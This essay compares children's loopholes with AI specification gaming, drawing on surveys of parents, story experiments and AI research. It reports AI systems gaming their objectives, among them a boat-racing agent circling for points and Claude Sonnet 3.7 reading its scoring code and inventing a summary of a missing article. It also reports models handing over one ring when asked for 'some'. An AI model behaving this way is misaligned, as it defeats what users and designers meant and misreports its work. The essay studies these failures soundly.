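# Children's Loopholes and AI Specification Gaming

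## What loopholes and specification gaming are

A person exploits a loophole when they understand the purpose of a request or rule but follow its words in a way that defeats that purpose. Both taxpayers and children do this. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behavior that looks much the same from the outside, in which an AI system satisfies the objective or instruction it was given in a way its designers or users did not want. Psychologists began studying children's loopholes systematically only in about 2021, partly with AI in mind.

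They also had their own families in mind. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, told his five-year-old son to put down a tablet. The boy laid it on the table and kept watching videos, which left Ullman upset but intrigued, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*. Ullman told the story again to BOLD, a child development website, with a phone instead of a tablet, and said of his son, "It's clear that he knew what I meant."

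### Four responses to one request

Here are four things a child might do after hearing "Put the tablet down."

| Response | What the child does | Fits the words? | Serves the purpose? | Child knows the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Puts the tablet away and stops watching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-compliance | Keeps hold of the tablet and keeps watching | No | No | Yes |
| Honest misunderstanding | Lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching | Yes | No | No |
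| Loophole | Lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching | Yes | No | Yes |

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, gave adults short stories, including one about a tablet, that ended in compliance, non-compliance or a loophole, and asked how much trouble the child would get into. Honest misunderstanding needs its own row because a parent can easily mistake it for a loophole. A child who thought the father was worried about someone dropping the tablet would do exactly what Ullman's son did. The two cases differ only in what the child knows, which a parent cannot see by watching.

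A definition based only on the act can't distinguish a loophole from a misunderstanding. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked children and language models to invent something "a little tricky" for a child in a story to do. They counted an answer as a loophole if it fit some possible reading of the parent's request but not the intended one, and as non-compliance if it fit no possible reading. The rule works for that task because the experimenter had already explained that the trick was to do what the parent said and not what the parent meant. Outside the laboratory, the same rule would also count children who had simply misunderstood the request.

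Loopholes can be hard to tell apart from honest misunderstandings, which has already made some data difficult to interpret. Some of the parents whom Bridgers and colleagues surveyed said their child first used loopholes at age two. The researchers thought it more likely that those children had honestly misunderstood, and *Learning Loopholes*, a larger set of four studies, puts the start at around five or six. Children can notice the ambiguity too. In one story, a parent tells a boy to stop playing on his Xbox and the boy picks up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old who heard it said the boy would be in either no trouble, because he might have thought the parent meant only the Xbox, or a little trouble, because maybe he knew and was doing it on purpose.

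That difference in trouble may also help explain why people use loopholes. The child wants to keep watching, but openly refusing to stop may make the parent angry, lead to punishment, or make the parent less trusting next time. These consequences are called the social penalty. A loophole lets the child keep watching and may reduce the penalty, partly because the parent cannot quite rule out a misunderstanding, which gives the child plausible deniability. It may also help if the parent finds the loophole funny. Once both sides know that the child understood, the child loses that deniability, and Bridgers and colleagues expect people to be less generous.

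### What an instruction leaves unsaid

The letter of a request is what its words literally require, and its spirit is what the person who made it wanted to achieve. Parents in the research reported many cases where a child followed the letter but not the spirit. One child, told to hold hands while crossing the road, held their own hand. Another, told not to go outside alone, took the dog. Another, asked to do "some reading", read one sentence. In a story the researchers based on such reports, a father says it is time to get in the tub, and his son climbs into the empty tub with his toys and keeps playing.

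Each of these parents left something out: whose hand, what sort of company, how much reading, the water. More careful wording would not have closed every loophole. If Ullman had said "Stop watching videos on the tablet," that would still have permitted games on the tablet and videos on a laptop. "No screens" would rule out both, but would leave open how long the ban lasts and whether it covers a television that someone else is watching in the same room. Any words added to fix an instruction can also be taken too literally. No instruction is ever complete, and in ordinary life none has to be, because listeners fill in the rest.

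Pragmatics is the everyday skill of working out what a speaker means from the words and their context, and also the study of that skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) gives the example of someone who answers a lunch invitation with "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." The reply doesn't explicitly decline, but the person who made the invitation understands it as a refusal. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained such cases with what he called the cooperative principle. People in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its shared purpose requires, so the listener assumes that the remark about a class has some bearing on the invitation. Using a loophole abuses this expectation. The father leaves things unsaid because he trusts the child to fill them in helpfully, but the child chooses not to.

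Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Someone who says that some athletes smoke usually conveys that not all of them do. The speaker can take that back without contradiction by adding "indeed, all of them do," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*. Strictly, Grice's term applies to statements, but commands convey unsaid things in much the same way.

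Implicatures can be taken back, which gives the child a loophole. Murthy and colleagues describe a father who tells his child that there will be no dessert "until you eat some beans." The child eats two and holds out a hand for a cookie. The father plainly meant a decent helping, but he said only "some", and two beans are some beans. He could have added "even two will do" without contradicting himself, so the child can act as if he had.

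Paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true, is the speaker's counterpart to the listener's loophole. Suppose Barb has to work this evening but plans to go to Paul's party afterwards. If someone asks whether she is going and she answers "I have to work," she misleads them without lying.

All of this depends on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and know. *Annoying behavior reflects children's growing understanding of people* (Wellman, 2017) describes a four-year-old who told his mother he was dressed for school and going out to play. She then saw him through the window in his pyjamas. The boy understood that his mother could believe something he knew to be false. In one standard psychological test of this understanding, a child finds that a candy box is empty and that the candy is in a plain box, then predicts where a newcomer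 who loves candy will look. Three-year-olds nearly always name the plain box, as if the newcomer knew what they know, while about 80 per cent of five-year-olds name the candy box.

Exploiting a loophole takes more than correctly guessing what someone believes. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), a person must represent their own goals, infer the other person's, and recognise that the two conflict and that the instruction is ambiguous.

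### How a machine comes to pursue a score

A machine can game its instructions without any of those four abilities. The older and simpler examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designers first write a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number. The system then tries actions, more or less at random at first. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure makes actions that led to high total rewards more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, this produces a policy, a settled way of choosing actions that brings in a lot of reward over the long run. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that receives a positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

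Such a system "pursues" a score in the sense that training kept whatever raised it. What the designers wanted influences the system only as far as the score reflects it. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, because what they want is hard to measure. Visible clutter, for example, is easier to measure than tidiness, so a designer might reward a household robot for reducing clutter. Dharna and colleagues note that the robot could then end up hiding things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. In a similar case from the children's stories, a mother tells her daughter that she does not want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The mother returns to find every toy in a heap on the bed.

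In the best-known real case, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. Players take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would do as a measure of racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players.

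The boat example is dated, because the agent learned a single game from a score and was neither told in words that it was in a race nor able to understand them. It remains useful because the mechanism is easy to see. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute failures of this kind to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm. In another of their cases, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but it is easy to forget one of these requirements. Designers have the same difficulty specifying a task with numbers that parents have with words. Better algorithms can make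 the problem worse, because a strong learner may find an odd solution that a weak one would have missed.

Language models also game specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a range of models, since overtaken by newer ones, on eight kinds of task that could be gamed. In most of the eight, every model gamed the task at least some of the time. In one task, a model had to summarise articles, but the file for one article was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked little more than the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

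Cases like the boat and the invented summary are also called reward hacking. Many people use that term and "specification gaming" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. Reward hacking is narrower and means raising a reward or test score without doing the intended task. Some researchers limit it further, to exploits during training. Specification gaming also includes cases with no score, where the system satisfies the wording of an instruction but defeats its point. For example, a model told to keep as many gold rings as it can might hand over a single ring when a user asks for "some". It has gamed an instruction without hacking a reward, and this is the case most like a child with two beans.

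### The question the comparison raises

AI researchers often say that a system "exploited a loophole". They generally mean that a gap in the specification allowed the system's behaviour, whether or not the system knew what anyone wanted. For psychologists, that knowledge is what distinguishes a loophole from an honest misunderstanding. This difference raises the question of whether children's loopholes can teach us anything about specification gaming in AI, or whether the two merely share a name.

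The psychologists who started this work doubted that the machines of the day misunderstood goals on purpose. Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021), in *Loopholes*, wrote that these machines no more did this than a bridge falls down out of laziness. Murthy and colleagues added that such algorithms do not recover the intended goal and then choose to act on another reading. Instead, the human designer notices that the goal was wrong. That is surely right about the boat, but less obviously right about the language models that Choi and colleagues tested. Some of these could state correctly that the user wanted more than one ring and still handed over just one.

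A machine's gaming is a loophole in the child's sense only if it meets three conditions. The system must have worked out what the person meant. That understanding must affect how it acts, which is a stronger condition than being able to give the right answer when asked. And another goal, from its training or instructions, must conflict with the person's. A child who lays the tablet on the table and keeps watching may also fail the first condition, which is why Ullman's confidence that his son understood him matters so much to the story.

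## Three views of what children's loopholes say about AI

People who compare children's loopholes with specification gaming tend to take one of three positions. On the same-cause view, children and AI systems both game rules because their goals differ from those of whoever gave the instruction, and the instruction is incomplete. On the surface view, the outcomes look alike, but AI gaming is not a loophole because the AI doesn't understand what anyone meant. On the growing-likeness view, earlier AI systems gamed rules without understanding the intent, while capable language models can recognise the intent and game the rules anyway, as older children do. These names are used here for convenience, and several authors discussed below hold parts of two views.

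### The same-cause view

Gaming needs both a difference in goals and a gap in the instruction. Suppose a mother asks her son to tidy the living room. If he wanted exactly the room she wanted, her vagueness would rarely matter, because he would decide the details much as she would. If she could spell out what to do with every object, and check afterwards, the difference in what they wanted would rarely matter, because he would have no details left to decide. People who hold the same-cause view think both conditions are nearly always present, because no two parties want exactly the same things and no instruction covers every detail. The argument doesn't depend on the listener being a child or having a mind.

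Economists know the problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every circumstance, but nobody writes one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, writing down the ones they do foresee takes time and money, and some terms are pointless because no court could tell whether anyone had kept them. The designer of a reward function faces much the same obstacles.

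In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield with observing that AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, has a "clear analogue" in principal-agent problems. These can arise whenever one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf. For example, an employer wants the work done well, but the employee would also like to go home early, and their contract covers only some of what the employer cares about.

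In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a mathematical model to study the effects of such an omission. In the model, an agent with limited resources pursues a goal that covers only part of what the principal wants. If a robot has only an hour and its reward counts only the living-room floor, every minute it spends on the kitchen lowers its score. Because its time is limited, leaving the kitchen out of the goal has much the same effect as telling the robot to neglect it.

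Human contracts are just as incomplete, yet most of them work tolerably well, partly because people are bound by more than the written terms. A gardener who agrees to clear the weeds by Friday knows without being told that the client does not want weedkiller in the fish pond. Custom supplies that term, and a court may also read it into the contract if the gardener ignores it. A robot rewarded for each weed it removes has no such term unless someone writes it in or the robot can work it out. The incomplete-contracts argument therefore leads to research on how people connect a bare agreement with the culture and law around it, and on how to build AI that can do the same. Children are an obvious group to study because they start without that knowledge and pick it up.

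Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026) recently tested the argument on laws, which also have gaps. They observe that regulations resemble reward functions, because they define measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often only partly specify what the institution behind them wants. The team built 72 simulated environments, from payroll limits in professional basketball to deep-sea mining under the United Nations' Law of the Sea, and had a small language model try to score as highly as it could in each. A second model judged whether the first had exploited a loophole. If it had, the researchers had the loophole patched, rewarded the model for its score and ran the cycle again.

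Simanaitis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Loopholes*, quotes Celina Zhao's account in *Science* of the results. Just under half of the environments came from real rules whose loopholes people had found and closed, and the small model rediscovered more than 60 per cent of those loopholes. In five environments the cycle ran for more than 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new and subtler gaps. Wei Liu, a member of the team, compared society to a reward function that nobody can ever patch completely.

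That result fits the same-cause view well, but the training rewarded the model for exploiting gaps. The experiment is good evidence that gaps keep appearing, but much weaker evidence that any agent would look for them. The argument as a whole has the same limit. Parents constantly make incomplete requests, and children don't exploit most of the gaps. Something must hold them back, and explaining why gaps exist doesn't identify it.

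### LaCroix's case for language

LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, accepts the comparison with principals and agents but thinks AI researchers focus too narrowly on incentives. LaCroix argues that the deeper problem is usually that one side knows something the other doesn't, and concludes that nobody can robustly align an AI system that lacks linguistic communication.

Children show that alignment is possible. People have always created agents with human-level intelligence, whose values may differ from their own and over whom they have limited control. Yet parents pass on goals, values and even subtle norms, much of it by talking.

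The main argument starts from a result in economics. If an agent had no private information, a principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, however much their goals differed. So differing goals are not enough to cause the problem, and they aren't necessary either. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They want the same thing but will usually lose, because the guesser doesn't know the number. If missing information causes the problem, any remedy has to move information from one side to the other, and complicated information needs a rich channel. Language is the richest channel people have, since they can combine words into new phrases and be as specific as they like.

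LaCroix describes several ways an agent's information can cause trouble, and they fit children well. A job applicant knows their own skill and the employer does not, just as only the boy with the tablet knows for certain whether he understood. An insured person can take risks that the insurer never sees, and a child can pick the tablet up again once his father has left the room. Sometimes both sides know the truth, but the agent misrepresents it because no third party could settle the matter. This is very close to a loophole, since father and son may both know what "put it down" meant, but the father can't prove it to a grandmother who takes the boy's side.

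A separate argument comes from the history of AI. Early programs followed hand-written rules and coped badly outside simple tasks because nobody could write a rule for every contingency. Machine learning removed much of that burden by letting systems learn how to act, but designers still fix the objective. LaCroix thinks fixed objectives are brittle in the way fixed rules were.

One proposed solution is to have the system infer the objective by watching people, but many objectives fit the same behaviour. A robot that sees someone put toys in a box could infer that the person wants a clear floor, wants the toys out of a toddler's reach, or enjoys filling boxes. People also make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want, and asking them is quicker than watching them.

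Loopholes fit awkwardly with LaCroix's argument. The boy with the tablet can find one because he understands language well, whereas a toddler who can't tell one reading from another has nothing to exploit. LaCroix partly answers this by saying that language is necessary for alignment but obviously not sufficient. That is fair, but it means the difference in goals matters more than LaCroix suggests. The economic result also holds in an idealised model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and few parents could write or enforce a contract of that kind even with a child who hid nothing.

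LaCroix also denies that present language models have this ability, arguing that learning to predict plausible words teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, which readers of the output supply. That puts LaCroix partly in the surface camp. But LaCroix allows that functional understanding alone might be enough to solve some of these problems, and says that a future model that was better aligned because it understood people would count in favour of the argument.

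### The surface view

During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block several thousand marching mill-workers. The riders formed a blockade but kept their horses still while the marchers ducked under them. Bridgers and colleagues open their 2025 paper on loopholes with this story because the riders knew exactly what their officers meant. Two paragraphs later, they turn to machines and repeat their 2021 comparison with the falling bridge.

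The line is a joke, but it contains an argument. Engineers explain a bridge's collapse in terms of loads and steel, and calling the bridge lazy adds nothing to the explanation. The same is true of a case that Bridgers and colleagues cite, in which algorithms learned to delete a game and so avoided the negative score for losing it. Losing lowered the score, deleting the game prevented the loss, and training kept whatever raised the score. This fully explains the behavior without mentioning what the designers meant. The Cossacks' behavior, however, can't be explained without including what the riders knew, because they would then seem to have misunderstood their order.

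Still, it is very easy to use the wrong description. A few lines before the bridge, Bridgers and colleagues themselves describe the algorithms as learning to "deliberately delete games".

In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues called the loophole reading of AI an anthropomorphization, meaning that it credits machines with human qualities they lack. In a later version of the work, *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans*, Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) wrote "likely anthropomorphization" instead. The hedge was sensible because they were comparing people with language models, and thought it unclear how far the models had the grasp of pragmatics that loopholes require.

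Ullman took a firmer line in 2026. He told Zhao for the Science article, in a remark that Simanaitis quotes, that models cannot yet infer the spirit of what someone means from the literal words, as people learn to do in childhood. This means that machines do not yet understand what people mean, whereas the bridge comparison means only that they do not misunderstand on purpose. The comparison could be true even of a machine that understood people perfectly and did what they wanted.

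This is hard to maintain as a general claim about language models, because most of those that Choi and colleagues tested could say that the user wanted more than one ring. It is more plausible for the small model in the simulated environments, which flagged only 37 per cent of its own loopholes when asked to criticise its work. But that model may have missed loopholes for reasons other than failing to grasp the rule's purpose.

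Bridgers and colleagues still think children are relevant to AI. They want to know how even young children work out what a request is for, and how they purposely twist it, because engineers could use the answer to build safer machines. They also planned to study the people who give the instructions, asking whether adults spell things out for a machine that they would leave unsaid to another person, and what sort of interface would help them add to an incomplete instruction as they go along. In 2025 they added that safeguarding against machines exploiting loopholes is a major challenge, whatever the machines intend.

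Supporters and critics of the same-cause view agree that instructions are incomplete and that machines need to get better at filling the gaps. They disagree about whether a machine that fills the gaps badly is doing the same thing as a child who exploits a loophole.

### The growing-likeness view

Unlike a falling bridge, a language model might have a model of what its engineers wanted. It learns to predict what people write to one another, which depends on what they take one another to mean, so a model that predicts well has probably captured some of that meaning. The boat in the lagoon had only its score, but a capable language model may have two readings of a request, a good idea of which one the user meant, and a goal that the other reading serves better. If it then acts on the other reading, it has chosen between known readings, as the child with the tablet does.

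Choi and colleagues argue for something close to this. In the gold-ring test, they told the models both to comply with the user and to keep the rings. They concluded that the strong models that exploited loopholes had reasoned about ambiguity and competing goals, and had not simply misunderstood. They also compare the models' abilities to child development. Some of the larger models could exploit loopholes, and the paper connects this with research suggesting that loopholes depend on theory of mind and on weighing pros and cons, which children develop relatively late. On this view, a strong language model is more like a seven-year-old who understands the request, and the boat-racing agent, if it resembles any child, is like a toddler who doesn't.

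The parallel is only suggestive. Children grow up and models get bigger for quite different reasons, and some models trained to reason at length did not exploit the ring loophole. Choi and colleagues take no position on whether models truly represent anyone's intentions, and they warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

A critic can also object that the researchers supplied the goal. Ullman's son wanted to watch videos, whereas the model had no reason to hold on to gold rings until someone told it to. But people exploit loopholes on behalf of others all the time. A tax adviser who finds one for a client may have no personal stake in the client's tax bill, and nobody concludes that the adviser misread the law. (Choi and colleagues cast the model as a tax agent in one of their scenarios.)

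A better version of the objection is that the model was being obedient. One party had told it to keep the rings, another asked for some, and it favoured the first. This explanation won't matter to a user who receives a single ring, but it should matter to anyone trying to fix the problem, because the remedy might be to change the standing instruction rather than the model.

The rings are a problem for LaCroix too. If the model knew what the user meant, then the user had communicated successfully and still lost out. LaCroix could reply that it was the user who lacked information, since the user presumably didn't know about the instruction to keep the rings.

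A machine could get better at finding loopholes without becoming more like a child. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, suggests that machines that take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them can find the loopholes before lawyers do. Such a machine might succeed because it attends to the wording and ignores the purpose. Bridgers and colleagues could still compare it to a bridge, even if it found more loopholes each year.

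### Four questions that divide the views

All three views could be true of different systems, so the useful question is which one fits a given case. They disagree about whether the child or AI system knows what the other party meant, what restrains it from exploiting loopholes, whether children and AI systems exploit the same thing and find it in the same way, and whether the same remedies work on both.

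The answers depend on one another. Explaining a rule's purpose should help a system that hadn't understood it, but will do little for one that understood the purpose and gamed the rule anyway, just as Ullman would have gained little by explaining to his son what "down" meant. The threat of a parent's anger can restrain only someone who expects that anger and cares about it. The following sections take up these questions, and the table gives the answers to expect if each view is right.

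| Question | Same-cause view | Surface view | Growing-likeness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gamer know what the other party meant? | Sometimes, but gaming happens either way | Children do; AI systems do not | Older children do; early AI systems did not; capable language models often do |
| What restrains the gamer? | In both cases, whatever brings the goals closer or fills the gap: penalties, checks, shared customs | The social penalty restrains children; AI systems have only their objective and training | The social penalty restrains children; something like it might restrain models that anticipate how people will react |
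| Do both game the same thing and find it in the same way? | Both game an incomplete specification; how they find the gap matters little | No: children reinterpret words, while AI systems settle on whatever scores well | Early AI systems differ from children; language models can also reinterpret words |
| Do the same remedies work? | Largely yes | No: designers have to correct the objective or build in a grasp of what people mean | More and more, though explaining the purpose is not enough once the system knows it |

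## When children begin to use loopholes and how often

Nearly all the figures on how often children use loopholes come from one survey of American parents. Bridgers and colleagues published it in 2021, and it is also the first of the four studies in *Learning Loopholes*, so the matching numbers in the two papers are the same result.

The age at which children begin to use loopholes matters for the growing-likeness view, which compares capable language models to older children. If children used loopholes at two, well before most can tell that another person believes something false, that would count against the comparison.

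### What the researchers asked

Bridgers and colleagues recruited 260 parents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. They reported on 425 children aged 3 to 18, with an average age of 8.7.

Bridgers and colleagues first gave parents a definition of a loophole, which required the child to have understood the request, and then four examples. In the first, a parent asks "Can you pass the salt?" and the child says yes but doesn't pass it. In the second, a child told "you can't have one" about cookies replies that they are eating two. The third was the phone laid on the table. In the fourth, a child with $5 who was told not to spend it all comes home with three cents. The researchers also explained that ignoring a request did not count, and neither did an honest mistake, such as passing apple juice to a parent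 who wanted grape.

Next, parents classified two short stories. In one, a version of the Xbox story, Nia's mother wants her to stop playing video games but says only "No more Xbox tonight," and Nia switches to her PlayStation. In the other, Avi's father tells him not to go outside by himself, and Avi goes out alone anyway. Parents could choose loophole, genuine misunderstanding, refusal, none of these or not sure. For Nia's story, 93 per cent of parents chose loophole, and for Avi's, 91 per cent chose refusal. The researchers then told parents whether they had chosen correctly.

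The 93 per cent figure shows that parents shared the researchers' idea of what a loophole looks like. It doesn't show that they could tell a loophole from a misunderstanding at home, with a real child who may not admit to anything. The parents had just read four examples of loopholes, and the story told them what Nia's mother wanted but not whether Nia knew it. The stories parents sent in about their own children are a better check. The researchers counted 206 of the 256 as loopholes, so about one in five was something else, even after the training.

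### How many children, how often and at what ages

Parents said that 60 per cent of the children had used loopholes, including 45 per cent who were doing so at the time or had done so recently and 15 per cent who used to. The children who used loopholes typically did so between once every few days and once every few weeks. If "a few" means three, that is roughly 17 to 120 loopholes a year, counting only those that a parent noticed.

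| | Average age | Range | Children whose parents answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began using loopholes | 5.6 | 2 to 13 | Current and former users |
| Used them most | 7.4 | 2 to 13 | Former users only |
| Stopped | 9.3 | 3 to 17 | Former users only |

The 60 per cent figure could be too high or too low. If a fifth of the reported users were doing something else, as in a fifth of the stories, the share would fall to about 48 per cent. Many of the children were siblings, so one parent with a broad idea of what counts as a loophole could add two or three users at once. But some of the children whose parents answered "never" were only three or four and may have started since, so the share who use loopholes at some point in childhood could be well above 60 per cent.

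### What the children exploited

Bridgers and colleagues list quantity, timing, scope, reference and knowledge among the many features of a request that children exploited in parents' examples. The child who did "some reading" by reading one sentence exploited quantity. Another child, told to stop jumping on "that couch," started jumping on the other one, which exploits reference, or what a word picks out. Holding your own hand to cross the road also exploits reference. Taking the dog outside exploits the scope of "alone," or what the word covers. A child might exploit timing by agreeing to brush their teeth before bed and doing it straight after lunch.

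Bridgers and colleagues conclude from this variety that loopholes don't depend on particular words or topics.

The examples covered many parts of family life, including household rules, safety, bedtime and dealings with other people. In *Following the Letter or Spirit*, a summary of the 2025 paper, Dinerstein reports that play and eating each accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the examples. The play examples were mostly about putting down screens, and the eating ones about getting round limits on sweets. Families may well argue about these things most, but the parents had also just read about a phone and a cookie, which could have brought similar incidents to mind.

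### How far to trust the ages

The average age at which children stop is the least reliable figure, because it includes only children who have already stopped. Suppose two children start using loopholes at six, and one stops at nine and the other at sixteen. If their parents take the survey when both children are twelve, only the first child's stopping age counts toward the average.

In the survey, 191 children were still using loopholes and only 62 had stopped. The average stopping age of 9.3 leaves out the 191, some of whom will go on for years, so the true average is probably higher, perhaps much higher. The figure for the peak has the same problem, because the researchers asked about it only when a child had stopped.

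With statistical methods for incomplete histories like these, a twelve-year-old who still uses loopholes would count as evidence that children can stop after age twelve. Following the same children for several years would be even better.

The starting age is more reliable but has its own errors. A four-year-old who will first use a loophole at eight counts as never having used one, which lowers the average. Reports of loopholes at age two also lower it if those children had simply misunderstood. Other errors raise it. A parent may charitably attribute a four-year-old's deliberate trick to confusion, and the parent of a seventeen-year-old must remember events from more than ten years ago.

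Two lines of evidence still suggest that loopholes usually start at around five or six. Earlier research found that between five and seven, children get better at working out unstated meanings and at reasoning about what one person thinks another believes, so Bridgers and colleagues expected loopholes to start at around that age. Scientific American reported that experiments with children, which don't rely on anyone's memory, also point to a change at about five. The survey alone could not show that these reasoning skills make loopholes possible, because the researchers did not measure the skills in the children whose parents took part.

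### What children and mothers say elsewhere

Researchers studying how children resist their parents have come across loopholes without looking for them. In *Flirting with resistance*, Kuczynski, Pitman and Twigger (2019) asked 40 children aged 9 to 13 in southwestern Ontario to record a spoken diary for five days, then interviewed each child for an hour about the rules at home and how they resisted them. Twelve of the 40 described what the researchers call minimal compliance, or following the letter of a request but not its spirit. A 13-year-old boy who didn't want to vacuum the living room vacuumed only the parts where people walked most. An 11-year-old said he could clean a very messy room in about 15 minutes, usually by throwing things into the closet or under the bed.

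These children had all reached the age at which loophole use is supposed to be fading. Twelve out of 40 may also be an undercount, because the questions were about resistance in general. Honest misunderstanding is much less of a concern here than in parents' reports, because the children were explaining their own motives.

Minimal compliance is a broader category than loopholes, though. Some of the twelve were using loopholes, and others were doing a bad job and hiding it. Someone who vacuums half a room has not vacuumed the room, even in the literal sense. The boy with the closet also relied on his mother not opening it, whereas Ullman's son kept watching his tablet in plain view and could still have said that he had put it down.

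Similar behavior appears at other ages. Kuczynski and colleagues note that an earlier study of teenagers also found minimal compliance. They also describe an analysis of young children's mealtime conversations, in which the children made small, well-timed moves towards doing what a parent had asked but did not finish doing it. These moves kept the parent from pressing harder, much as a loophole can, but they don't require the child to find a second meaning in the request.

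Mothers describe children's resistance differently. Burke and Kuczynski (2018), in *Jamaican Mothers’ Perceptions of Children’s Strategies for Resisting Parental Rules and Requests*, interviewed 30 mothers of 8- to 12-year-olds in and around Kingston and asked each to recall four recent incidents. They sorted the answers into negotiation, open refusal, ignoring or avoiding the request, arguing, and "attitude," which meant obeying while huffing or hissing through the teeth. The categories did not include obeying only the letter of a request. In *Deconstructing noncompliance*, mothers of children in a clinical sample described four open forms of resistance (refusing, ignoring, negotiating and delaying), which did not include it either.

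Jamaican children may still use loopholes. The Canadian evidence came from children and the Jamaican evidence from mothers, and a mother who finds a room that looks tidy may not know that her child resisted. Bridgers and colleagues gave American parents a definition of a loophole and asked about it, but nobody did this with the Jamaican mothers.

Still, the Jamaican interviews raise a problem for the idea that children use loopholes to avoid punishment. Half of the mothers said they responded to resistance with physical punishment, so these children had strong reasons not to refuse openly. Yet two-thirds of the mothers said their child simply said no. Either the threat of punishment steers children towards loopholes less than one would expect, or the children did use loopholes and the mothers missed them or didn't think of them as resistance.

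No comparable survey of loopholes outside the United States seems to exist. Bridgers and colleagues point out that folktales about outwitting an evil spirit by twisting its words are common enough to form their own genre. This suggests that the idea is old and widespread, but it doesn't show when children pick it up.

Evidence from schools is even thinner. Jerebine, Fitton-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *All the fun stuff, the teachers say, ‘that’s dangerous!’*, reviewed 31 studies of what children in 11 countries thought about safety and risk at playtime. Rules, supervision and limits on equipment often stopped the children from playing as they wanted. This gives children a reason to look for loopholes, but the review was about risk and was not designed to count how often they twist a rule's wording.

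### Why loophole use might decline

Some of the apparent decline after about age nine may come from how the survey counted. But the parents of 62 children said their child had stopped using loopholes, which still needs explaining. Those children are very unlikely to have lost the ability, since BOLD notes that adults use loopholes too.

Bridgers and colleagues suggest that older children find it harder to claim a misunderstanding. A five-year-old might really think that "put the phone down" is about where the phone is, but a twelve-year-old could not plausibly claim this. Some parents in the survey admitted that their child's loopholes made them laugh, and one attributed them to "added brainpower," but the researchers think loopholes seem less funny and clever with repetition.

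Children may also learn from experience that loopholes don't save them from punishment, or that they make a parent angrier. Dinerstein reports that the older children in one of the later experiments expected a loophole to get a child into as much trouble as refusing. This is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that the expectation makes children stop using loopholes.

The Ontario interviews suggest another possibility, that older children have better options. Of the 40 children, 33 described breaking rules out of their parents' sight, and 21 said they negotiated. A boy who can play his Game Boy under the covers, as one nine-year-old did, has less need to argue about what "bedtime" means. Parents may also see less of what older children do, so some of the decline may be in what parents notice.

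None of these studies directly tests the explanations, which make different predictions. If children stop using loopholes because their parents no longer believe them, they should keep using them with people who don't know them well, such as a substitute teacher. If they have switched to negotiating and hiding things, they should resist about as often as before, and should return to loopholes when a parent refuses to negotiate and is always in the room.

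## Evidence that children who use loopholes understand what was meant

Parents who reported a loophole in the survey were inferring what their child had understood from how the child behaved. Bridgers and colleagues also questioned children directly, first in a pilot with 20 participants and then in three larger experiments. The children's answers make it unlikely that school-age children use loopholes only because they take words literally. But the questions were about characters in stories, and the researchers did not observe the children using loopholes themselves.

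### What a loophole demands

In one of the stories, Gemma is eating M&M's when her father says "No more M&M's today," and she switches to gummy bears. For this to be a loophole, Gemma must:

1. know that her father wants her to stop eating sweets;
2. know that she wants to keep eating them;
3. see that they can't both get what they want;
4. notice that his words could also mean M&M's and nothing else; and
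5. expect less trouble for eating gummy bears than for carrying on with the M&M's.

The rival explanation is that Gemma is literal-minded. She hears a ban on M&M's and obeys it, but she still wants sweets, so she finds some that nobody has banned. She would not realize that she had defeated the purpose of the request.

Children often prefer literal meanings. AlphaGalileo's *Why do children take things so literally?* describes two experiments in which Neff and Falkum asked children to choose the picture that best fitted "Show me the head with the spaghetti." The children chose the metaphorical picture when no picture fitted the words literally, but they chose the literal picture when there was one. Every loophole has a literal reading, so a child who can work out what a parent meant may still take the words at face value.

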